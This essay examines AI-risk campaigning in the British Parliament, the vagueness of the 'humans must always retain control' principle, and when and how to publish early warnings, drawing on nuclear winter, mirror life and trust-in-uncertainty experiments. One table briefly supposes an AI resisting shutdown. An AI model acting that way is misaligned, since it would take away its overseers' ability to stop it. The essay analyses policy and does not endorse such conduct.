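The campaign group ControlAI has warned British lawmakers in person that AI could cause human extinction. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes its meetings between late 2024 and May 2025 with members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Around 80–85% of these lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staffer thought ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes.

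The briefings open with the 2023 sentence on extinction and its list of signatories. García Martínez explains that if a campaigner just asserts that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker asks "How so?" and the campaigner has to prove it on their own authority. A lawmaker who is shown the list reads the names, sometimes remarks that Bill Gates is there too, and asks why the people building AI are worried, and the campaigner then begins to explain.

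The AI Impacts polls would suggest the opposite choice, because expert opinion was the least effective argument for raising the public's estimates of the risk. But this opening has a different aim. A lawmaker deciding whether to give the subject another half hour may mainly want to know whether serious people think it is serious, and a list of names shows that they do. ControlAI has not compared this opening with any other, so nobody knows how much it contributes.

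ControlAI ends its briefings by asking lawmakers to support a campaign statement. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a priority, that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had signed it.

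The wording makes the statement easier to sign than it sounds. A lawmaker could sign without believing that extinction is likely, because the sentence that mentions "extinction" reports what other people have said. Signing also doesn't require support for a ban on superintelligence, which ControlAI now seeks, because the demand is for something the government had already promised.

According to García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with parliamentarians themselves. These numbers don't show that about 80% of briefings succeed, since some supporters joined because of a colleague or a constituent, and other ControlAI staff may also have held briefings. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* counts over 200 parliamentarians briefed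 and more than 110 British supporters, but the 200 may include lawmakers in other countries. By July 2026 there were more than 125 supporters, according to Fortune (2026), in a Parliament whose House of Commons alone has 650 seats.

The one-in-three figure also doesn't show that the briefings changed anyone's mind. The lawmakers had agreed to a meeting about AI risk, and ControlAI at first sought out those interested in AI. Some might have signed after reading a one-page letter. García Martínez also mentions outside causes, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, which would have made lawmakers more receptive no matter who briefed them.

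These outside causes can have large effects. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local elected officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The officials received no briefing as part of the survey. A campaign that met with them between the two surveys might have attributed the whole change to its own work.

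A comparison group would separate the two, and every lawmaker could still get a briefing. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes meeting about 75 legislators in a southern American state. He had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator. On average, about 19 legislators were briefed on each bill and 56 were not, so he could compare their positions on it. ControlAI could similarly choose at random which requests to make of each lawmaker, such as supporting an amendment, asking a minister a question or joining a committee inquiry, and then count how many do each.

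### What lawmakers need that voters don't

Halfway through one of ControlAI's explanations, a parliamentarian interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian pointed out that being well informed about the danger did not tell anyone how to act. García Martínez now raises possible next steps earlier in the meeting. Low efficacy weakens fear appeals to the public in a similar way, but policymakers need more specific suggestions. A voter can sign a petition asking the government to act, whereas backbenchers and ministers need different actions suited to their respective powers.

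Supporters in Parliament have since raised superintelligence in debates and questioned ministers about it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an amendment on catastrophic AI risk that 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored, though the House had not yet considered it when the post appeared. ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members, rather than the government, very rarely become law. These acts are still better evidence of commitment than a signature, because they take more work and the sponsor has to answer for the details.

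Lawmakers also need political cover, something that makes a position safe to take. ControlAI brings polls and recent newspaper articles to its meetings, and lawmakers often ask to keep the articles. The polls persuade partly because few people in the room will ask what alternatives the pollster offered, though the choice of alternatives can change the result a great deal. ControlAI's British subscribers have also sent over 10,000 emails, according to the forum post. Winett and colleagues suggest that when legislators are entrenched, advocates may do better to persuade constituents, who can give their representatives "political permission" to change position.

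The campaign's history fits this. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. García Martínez attributes the early difficulty partly to the risk of being among the first to take a stance. But the team was also refining its explanation, and AI was increasingly in the news, so recruiting supporters could have become easier even without safety in numbers.

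The messenger may matter more to policymakers than to the public. In experiments in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate citizen advocate or professional lobbyists did. Presumably a legislator can rely on the staffer's summary without wondering what it leaves out. If the finding holds for AI, campaigners might achieve more by giving parliamentary researchers accurate material than by improving their own pitch.

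A lawmaker has to defend the claim later, when the campaigner isn't there. García Martínez therefore looks for arguments that people can repeat in their own words, such as "AI is grown, not built", and advises against dense technical detail. The arguments also have to hold up when opponents look for weak points. ControlAI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "maybe" 3% of how AI systems work is now understood. A lawmaker who uses this striking figure should expect someone to ask what it is 3% of.

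The comparison with other industries is stronger. Engineers have to show that a bridge is safe before people drive over it, and the argument is that AI companies should have to do the same for their systems. A critic can reply that engineers know how to calculate the load on a bridge, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI, so the rule would amount to a ban. Many campaigners intend that result, but a lawmaker who has agreed only to "regulation" may be surprised to be defending a ban.

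Policymakers also raise unexpected objections. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, because "That is what boards are for!" A briefer who had prepared only for questions about rogue machines would have been unable to answer this objection.

### "Humans must always retain control"

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that nations should unite behind a single principle: "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In its account of that month's talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, China used almost the same words, saying that AI should be "always under human control".

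Governments like the phrase because hardly anyone will argue publicly for the opposite. It contains no probability or date, so events can't prove a forecast wrong, and it doesn't mention extinction, so a minister can use it without sounding sensational. Rival governments can both adopt it without agreeing on which of them would have to give something up. It also avoids comparing AI with nuclear war, which put some people off the 2023 sentence.

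The phrase leaves out who has to do what. It could mean at least four things, and they lead to very different policies.

| What "human control" could mean | What it would require | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each important decision | Staff with the time and knowledge to refuse | Approval as a formality, if the AI works too fast to follow |
| People can switch the system off | A shutdown that works even if the AI resists | Almost anything until someone decides to use it |
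| Elected governments decide how AI develops | Licensing, or powers to block a release | A government that races ahead on purpose |
| Nobody builds AI they can't show to be controllable | A halt at the point where the evidence runs out | Less powerful systems |

A chief executive who alone commands a superintelligent system would satisfy the second meaning, since a human would be in control. Most people who applaud the phrase probably have something more democratic in mind. Burnham said elected governments should shape AI's future, but an authoritarian government could accept the same phrase and take it to mean control by its own officials.

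Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If nobody can show that humans would keep control of the next generation of AI, the principle that humans must always keep control seems to rule out building it for now, but Burnham's proposals don't include a halt.

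They do include four "guardrails", which he wants in an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. One is that AI should do what we want and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. This is a fair definition of control, but it describes a result without giving anyone a duty. Two others are more useful because they specify who must act. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. A government could write either into law and later find out whether a company had complied. The remaining one, that the public can be confident AI is a force for good, would be very hard to enforce.

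The institute's wording is also a better model for a lawmaker than the campaign's. García Martínez writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". Nobody has proved this, and a hostile questioner could press a lawmaker on it. The institute makes the weaker claim that no reliable proof of safety exists, which is much harder to attack and supports nearly the same caution.

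This evidence doesn't show that ControlAI prompted Burnham's remarks. García Martínez had briefed the Prime Minister's office by February 2026, but Burnham cited recent conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. He also spoke days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had helped to carry out, and less than three months after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Any of these could have been enough to prompt his remarks.

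The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards will have to specify what a developer must demonstrate before release and who can refuse permission. Governments that agreed on the phrase may then find that they had different rows of the table in mind.

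## When should a warning be published before it is finished?

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that the evidence people should demand before accepting a claim depends on what would happen if they were wrong. She contrasts emergency rooms with criminal courts. Doctors admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal, while courts require more evidence and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person seems worse. The risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim is called inductive risk.

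A simple formula gives the probability above which it makes sense to act:

threshold = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

If a missed heart attack is 99 times as bad as a needless admission, doctors should admit anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. I invented both ratios, but they show how a 50% chance can be more than enough to admit a patient and far too low to convict a defendant.

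Douglas thinks scientists face the same trade-off long before they publish. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats either no dioxin, an industrial pollutant, or one of three doses of it, and checked their livers for tumours two years later. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same liver slides and arrived at different cancer rates. Classing the doubtful cases as healthy makes dioxin look safer, which favours weaker rules, while classing them as cancerous does the reverse. In the 1990s, Maine weakened its water-quality standards based on an industry-sponsored re-examination.

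One reply is that scientists should report how uncertain they are and let governments weigh the harms. Douglas answers that an estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong, so somebody still has to decide whether it is good enough to use. That's true, but the estimate is still worth having. If a warning gives a range of probabilities, a cautious reader and a sceptical one can each apply their own threshold, which they can't do if they are told only that the danger is real.

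*Inductive Risk*, an overview of the debate, reports that some philosophers accept Douglas's argument only for policy advice and perhaps for "fast science". An early warning of catastrophe is usually both policy advice and fast science.

### A low bar for attention

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) applies similar reasoning to catastrophes, arguing that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price objects that the journal couldn't have had enough expertise to dismiss the danger with the certainty that such high stakes require. He takes no position on how large the danger is.

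One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Even without proof that the seals would fail, a modest chance of it was reason enough to wait for warmer weather.

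Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a crude safety standard for a technology that might kill everyone. Nobody can show that advanced AI will be that safe, so by his rule governments should look into the danger.

Someone who thinks a technology has a 2% chance of causing a disaster has good reason to ask for an investigation, but not to announce that the disaster is coming. Similarly, a doctor who admits a patient because of a 2% chance of a heart attack shouldn't tell the family that the patient is having one.

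The astronomer Carl Sagan seems to have held the opposite view. Sagan (1983) begins *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* by stating that apocalyptic predictions "require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than other claims. That is a good standard for believing a prediction, but it would be self-defeating as a standard for taking one seriously, because there is little evidence of a new danger until somebody takes it seriously enough to study it.

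Price's rule is open to abuse, since someone who wants attention can make up for a tiny probability by claiming an enormous harm. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all eight billion people comes to an average of 0.008 deaths, which is negligible. But if the victims include enough future generations, the same tiny chance can outweigh everything else a government does. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable but replies that it doesn't apply to AI, where the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. For other technologies, he would rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, which helps only if outsiders can tell who the experts are.

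### Publishing now or waiting

Even a warning that meets Price's standard may be better next year than today. Suppose a small team has a rough draft explaining how a technology could cause a catastrophe, and a government is due to make a decision the team hopes to influence. The numbers in this example are invented.

Influencing the decision is worth 100. If the team releases the draft now, it has a 5% chance of doing so and a 15% chance of making an error that costs 20, through lost credibility and any harm done by people who act on the mistake. Publishing now is therefore worth

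0.05 × 100 − 0.15 × 20 = 5 − 3 = 2

A finished version would have a 7% chance of influencing the decision, if it is still open, and only a 5% chance of the same error. If q is the chance that the decision closes first, waiting is worth

(1 − q) × 0.07 × 100 − 0.05 × 20 = 6 − 7q

Waiting is better unless q, the chance of missing the decision, is above 4/7, or about 57%. So the team should keep working on the draft even if that chance is 50%. If it would shelve the finished version after missing the decision, it would also avoid the risk of publishing an error when the warning could no longer help, and the threshold would rise to 67%.

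The team could also release a short version now, labelled as provisional, and the full one later. Suppose the short version contains only the best-checked claims, and has a 3% chance of influencing the decision and a 5% chance of an error that does 20 units of harm. The full version adds another 5% chance of influence if the decision is still open. Whether or not it is, the full version carries the same 5% chance of an error. Together the two versions are worth 6 − 5q.

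| Chance that the decision closes first | Release the whole draft now | Wait | Short version now, full version later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 30% | 2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 57% | 2 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 2 | −0.3 | 1.5 |

With these numbers, publishing twice is better than waiting whenever the decision might close first, and better than releasing the whole draft unless the chance of the decision closing first is above 80%. But a small change in the numbers could erase the advantage over waiting. The short version takes time to write, and journalists may treat the full one as old news. If these problems reduced the full version's extra chance of influence from 5% to 4%, waiting would be slightly better in the 30% row. Revising a warning in public could also damage trust in it, which researchers can test in experiments.

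The team's interests can distort the calculation. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, points out that scientists who raise novel dangers may face disapproval both for being doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. Suppose the team counts the harm from an error as 60, because it includes the damage to its members' careers. Publishing now would be worth 5 − 9 = −4 to them, so they would rather say nothing, even though everyone else would be better off if they published.

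Publishing a warning early is most valuable when the decision is about to be made, when people can easily correct the claims, and when nobody else is giving the warning. Real cases rarely meet all three conditions.

### Nuclear winter

On 30 October 1983, three weeks before ABC broadcast *The Day After*, more than ten million Americans received the Sunday magazine *Parade* with a half-darkened Earth on its cover. Inside, *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983) described computer models that Sagan and four colleagues had used to study the climate after a nuclear war. Dust and the smoke from burning cities would block most of the sunlight. In the baseline case of a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures on land fell to −25°C except near the coasts and stayed below freezing for months. Most survivors would starve. Even 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's weapons, would be almost as bad if the bombs fell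 on cities.

The scientific paper came out in *Science* on 23 December, nearly eight weeks later. The findings had been reviewed before Sagan publicized them, though. His article in *Foreign Affairs* mentions an April meeting where almost 100 scientists discussed them in detail, and Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that *Science* had already accepted the paper. But scientists outside the review had to wait for the details while the public argument went on.

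Smithsonian magazine attributes Sagan's decision not to wait to his belief that science alone wouldn't make the danger real to policymakers who thought a nuclear war could be won, or at least survived. In *Foreign Affairs*, he called for cutting the arsenals to a small percentage of their size as rapidly as possible. Both are reasons for urgency, but neither explains why the *Parade* article had to come out in October. The imminent arrival of American missiles in West Germany might explain the timing, but the article doesn't mention them.

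The date probably had more to do with a conference in Washington that began the next day, Halloween. Sagan told the scientists and reporters there that he wished his findings were "only a ghost story" (Fellman, *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*). Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account, reports that the organisers had hired a public relations firm in April, the same month as the scientific review. Publicising a conference is normal, but hiring the firm that early made the science easier to dismiss as a campaign.

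Later research mostly lowered the original estimates. Russell Seitz (2016), in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, argues that the first model, which represented the atmosphere in only one dimension, overestimated the smoke, and that three-dimensional models have since "dramatically reduced" the projected cooling. Thompson and Schneider were already reassessing the theory by June 1986, in *Nuclear winter reappraised*. Seitz is a committed critic, but a more neutral review, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), also found that some studies in the 1980s predicted a much smaller effect than Sagan's. Since 2007, most studies of a smaller war between India and Pakistan have predicted global effects, but one from Los Alamos National Laboratory found negligible ones. Scouras and colleagues consider the science unresolved.

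Waiting eight weeks would not have prevented the mistakes, because the *Science* paper presented the same research. Sagan would have had to wait years for better models. But he could have claimed less in October. The 100-megaton result depended entirely on the amount of smoke from city fires, which Seitz thinks the model got wrong. Sagan nevertheless told *Parade* readers that the threshold for nuclear winter was "very low", and he proposed cutting the arsenals below it.

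Near the end of the article, he admitted that he and his colleagues might have left out something important and that the effects could be more modest. He then asked "where does conservatism lie" when billions of people could die, in expecting the truth to be milder than the models suggest or in expecting it to be harsher. This is a very good statement of inductive risk. It justifies taking nuclear winter seriously, but it doesn't make the estimate of −25°C more accurate.

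The warning led Congress to hold hearings and order the Department of Defense to assess the research. In its 1985 report, the department concluded that the findings only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, which was already American policy, and rejected any relaxation of deterrence. The administration had drawn much the same conclusion from *The Day After*.

According to Smithsonian magazine, some scientists resented Sagan's use of his fame for advocacy, and people's feelings about him affected how they judged the research. Scouras and colleagues attribute the government's later loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but they also blame the mixture of science and politics, impractical policy proposals and the difficulty of resolving the science. A quieter launch might have avoided some of the resentment, but it might also have reached far fewer people.

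### When the decision is still years away

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Natural DNA is right-handed, and the amino acids in natural proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the opposite handedness, and many of the body's immune defences might not work against it.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) appeared as a commentary in *Science* on 12 December 2024, and the scientists released a technical report the same day. The report is 299 pages long, according to Zimmer (2024) in the *New York Times*. Doubters could start checking the warning that day, which Sagan's critics could not do in October 1983.

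The scientists had time to prepare the long version first. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, estimate that somebody could build such organisms within 10 to 30 years, and Stanford University (2024) described them as "not imminent". The scientists also believed that nobody was trying to make one, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In the invented example, if another year's work on the report had carried a 2% chance of missing the decision, waiting would have been worth 5.86, compared with 2 for publishing a draft. A vague early alarm would have gained very little, and it might have made other biologists trust the careful version less.

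A false alarm would also have done fairly little harm. If mirror bacteria turned out to be harmless, the main loss would be some research that nobody was then doing. Part of that loss would fall on the people giving the warning, since several of them had worked towards mirror life. In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse call the risks uncertain and conclude that it is best not to find out. Because stopping would lose little and might prevent a global catastrophe, the formula for the threshold supports their conclusion even if the danger is quite unlikely. It would support a ban much less clearly for a technology that millions of people already use.

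### When the subject moves faster than the report

A yearly report is a poor fit for a subject that changes every few months. The first International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025. By October, its leaders had concluded that one report a year was far too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites a study of the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, which rose from about 40 minutes in January to more than two hours in August. Scores on a very hard set of expert questions rose from about 5% to 25% over roughly the same period. By that autumn, the January report was still an accurate description of the systems it covered, but companies had already replaced them.

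On 15 October 2025, the team published the first of two Key Updates, on AI's capabilities and their implications for risk. The Australian Department of Industry's *First key update* (2025) dates the second to November. The next full report followed on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

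These updates were short, finished documents. Bengio and colleagues saved time by covering less, while aiming to keep the main report's standards, its expert input and the backing of 30 countries and several international organisations. This is a useful variation on the short version in the worked example, because a team can often finish a narrow document properly in the time it would take to write a careless broad one.

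The first update also contains an example of inductive risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released new models with extra safeguards related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of them could definitively show that its model was dangerous, but they couldn't rule it out either, so they acted on much less than proof, as the emergency room did.

Sometimes a warning has to be published early so that it is ready for a meeting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for a United Nations dialogue on AI. The panel says that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but may have no time left to act if they wait until that evidence is clear. Its next annual report, for a second meeting in New York in May 2027, would have been too late for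 Geneva.

However, delegates had only five days to read a report on seven subjects. The panel published the executive summary in six languages and the full report in only two, so many delegates probably relied on the summary. The dialogue also reconvenes in New York ten months later, so the Geneva meeting was hardly the last chance to inform it. The case for publishing in July depends on how much governments settled in Geneva that would be hard to change in New York.

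Researchers who study warnings have the same difficulty. In its funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab says its project could fail if debates about governing AI move faster than its research. It planned to share preliminary findings throughout the project and to "prioritise rapid dissemination over exhaustive analysis". Sharing early findings makes sense if campaigners are choosing their messages next month and would otherwise guess. But an early ranking of messages can redirect a lot of money, and it tends to circulate without the details that show how much the ranking matters. The lab's index of willingness to act has already reached campaigners without those details.

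### Mistakes that people can correct

AI Impacts did something similar with its polls on arguments about AI risk. It called the work "small and scrappy" and told readers that it had done no careful analysis or error checking. It published the data, asked people to report mistakes and invited others to run better surveys. A wrong average in a poll like this is easy to correct, because anyone can download the answers and recalculate it. Hardly anyone will have based an important decision on it in the meantime.

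Suppose an error in the team's draft would do 5 units of harm instead of 20, because readers would soon spot it and the team could fix it. Publishing now would be worth 5 − 0.75 = 4.25, and waiting would be worth 6.75 − 7q, where q is the chance that the decision closes first. The team should publish now if q is above about 36%, compared with 57% before.

The nuclear winter warning was much harder to correct. Few people could run the climate models needed to check the temperatures, and the corrections didn't reach the same audience. Thompson and Schneider published their reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs*, which most of *Parade*'s readers would not have read. A writer who releases an early warning through a mass-market magazine should ask whether the magazine would print a correction and whether anyone would read it.

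A vivid scenario is riskier to publish half-finished than a set of figures, because false stories have a stronger effect on beliefs than false numbers. The *AI 2027* team could change the dates in its model, but the year is still in the title. The International AI Safety Report is easier to correct because it makes no specific policy recommendations. When a figure goes out of date, the next update can replace it without withdrawing any advice.

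Sagan could have warned *Parade* readers of the danger in a way that was easy to correct later. He could have written that smoke from burning cities might cool the ground enough to destroy harvests far from the war. He could have added that the first model predicted a drop in temperature severe enough to starve most survivors, but that better models might change the figure greatly. Later research would then have revised a number that readers already knew was provisional. The article would have been less frightening, and perhaps fewer people would have read it.

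### When nobody else is giving the warning

Some warnings will never be finished. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would be lethal. He had spent years on the subject and failed several times to write a well-organised account. He says that readers had different objections, and some complained loudly if he didn't address theirs at the start. He gave up and published a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He wasn't happy with it, but "the alternative was publishing nothing".

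The worked example assumes that the team will finish the warning. If there is only a 30% chance of that, waiting is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 even if the decision stays open forever, which is less than the 2 for publishing now. Writers tend to overestimate how likely they are to finish, and several failed attempts are good evidence that the next one will fail too.

Yudkowsky also thought nobody else would write such a document. He complained that no one had done so before him, although he had been busy with other things for about five years. Some readers disagreed about how much was missing. One said that little in the list was unpublished and that it was valuable because it put everything in one short place. Collecting scattered arguments is still useful if newcomers would otherwise never find them.

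Yudkowsky also chose the tone deliberately. He wrote in the comments on the post that he had spent years being politer and less personal, and that people would "nod along and go on living their lives". He expected the blunter version to fail too, but preferred to fail in a different way. One commenter replied that the change of tone had led them to make different life decisions. Another thought most of the post was good but considered it counterproductive to insult people who might help. These two comments can't show which reaction was more common.

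The list was fairly well suited to early release. It was written for people who already knew the basic arguments, and it directed everyone else to a different introduction. Yudkowsky said that some of his analysis was certainly mistaken, and because the reasons were numbered, critics could dispute one without addressing the rest. A commenter soon raised five concerns that the list had left out, and Yudkowsky urged them to turn these into a separate post. But the list made its central claim with great confidence, and a general admission of error gives readers little help if they can't tell which of the 43 reasons are weak.

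Publishing "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in 2022 didn't stop Eliezer Yudkowsky from writing a more accessible version later. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares for general readers, came out in 2025. If he had held the list back until the book was ready, readers would have gone without it for three years, during which ChatGPT appeared and governments began to pay attention to AI.

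The argument for speed is much weaker when others are already giving the same warning. The 5% chance of influence in the worked example should include only the influence the team adds. If a better-known group is about to publish something similar, and the team's draft would add only a 2% chance of influencing the decision, releasing it is worth 2 − 3 = −1. The team would do more good by sending the other group its best argument or checking that group's figures before publication.

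People who are the only source of a warning can sometimes still take time to prepare it. The mirror-life scientists were among the few who understood the danger, and some of them had worked towards the technology, so they had a strong duty to speak at some point. But it would be at least a decade before anyone could build the organisms, so they lost little by taking the time to assemble 299 pages of evidence first.

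## How do audiences respond to stated uncertainty and revised warnings?

People who publish a warning early usually know that part of it may be wrong. Admitting this may lose them some trust straight away, but sounding certain may lose them more later, when they have to correct themselves. Researchers have often measured the immediate loss, mostly with statistics about health, the economy and the climate, but have measured the later loss less often.

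### Ranges and vague hedges

Much of the evidence on admitting doubt comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In its first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust in the number and in the people who had written the report.

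| Average trust, out of 7 | Figure alone | Figure with a range | Figure with a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| In the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on trust in the number or trust in its source, but the vague sentence lowered both. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments, the range did lower trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with the range, which could easily be chance, and by 0.21 with the vague sentence.

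It is reasonable for people to trust a number slightly less after learning that it is less certain than it looked. A vague statement of uncertainty may do more damage than a range because it leaves them to guess how wrong the number could be. Surprisingly, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. They also didn't seem to notice the word "estimated", so that word alone warns hardly anyone that a number is uncertain.

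The results were similar outside the laboratory. In October 2019, BBC News randomly showed readers different versions of a live article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. However, these readers already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7, and few campaigners can expect that much goodwill.

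*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The text said that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and the range was 10% to 34%. Again, only the vague sentence clearly lowered trust in the source, and only by 0.12 points out of 7. In a second study, 2,309 Britons read about either current daily deaths or deaths expected the following week. Those who read the forecast rated their figure as more uncertain than those who read the current figure did, but no less trustworthy.

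Findings differ across studies. Kerr and colleagues mention a Covid-19 experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of deaths as a range. People can also react in opposite ways even when the average effect is near zero. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of people in some earlier studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

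Audiences may find uncertainty harder to accept when it has no stated limits. In an experiment on sea-level forecasts described by Stanford News (2019), adding a best and a worst case to the most likely figure raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. But trust fell when scientists acknowledged that storms could make the effects worse in ways they couldn't fully predict, according to *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*. Warnings about a new technology nearly always involve some factor whose effects can't be fully predicted. Leaving it out would be dishonest, so people who write these warnings may have to accept some loss of trust.

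### Disagreement among experts

People react worse to experts who disagree than to experts who are unsure. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) distinguish uncertainty about a number, gaps in knowledge, and disagreement among people or data sources. Uncertainty about a number usually has a neutral or positive effect on credibility, but disagreement often lowers it. In one experiment they describe, conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer lowered trust in scientists. The effect was larger when researchers or findings disagreed than when a single source changed its advice.

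People who publish early may lose less trust by changing their own minds than by disputing publicly with their colleagues. This is a problem for anyone quoting the odds of extinction from AI, since those odds vary mainly because experts disagree. "Experts say anything from 1% to 50%" describes a dispute, even though it looks similar to a statement of one person's doubt, such as "I'd say 10%, but it could be 3% or 25%."

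Gretton and Mastroianni suggest presenting a united front where experts do agree. The one-sentence statement of 2023 did this by leaving out the probability. But Gretton and Mastroianni also cite a study in which greater agreement among experts increased support for environmental policy among people who trusted scientists and reduced it among those who didn't, possibly because the agreement looked like collusion. A long list of signatories could backfire in the same way.

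It also matters who disagrees. In 2020, some Americans read a quote in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged Covid-19 models. Their support for using the models to guide reopening dropped by 13%, according to Cornell University's summary, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). Criticism from Republicans had little effect, apparently because people expected it. By analogy, a warning about AI may lose more credibility when a fellow campaigner disputes it than when a technology company does. If so, writers have a good reason to show drafts to sympathetic critics before publishing.

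### When a projection changes

The Cuomo test was one of five experiments that Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran with more than 6,000 Americans in May and June 2020 and reported in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*. They also tested messages that emphasized the most alarming projections and the consequences of ignoring them. The Cornell summary gives the example of an article that called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". Such messages raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science.

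But projections made in the first months of a pandemic often change, and Kreps and Kriner conclude that reversals "may temper these effects or even reduce scientific trust". Their wording is cautious, so the evidence for a later loss is weaker than the evidence for the early gain. A campaigner with one vote to win next week could therefore be tempted to exaggerate, although someone who expects to give more warnings has more to lose if trust falls.

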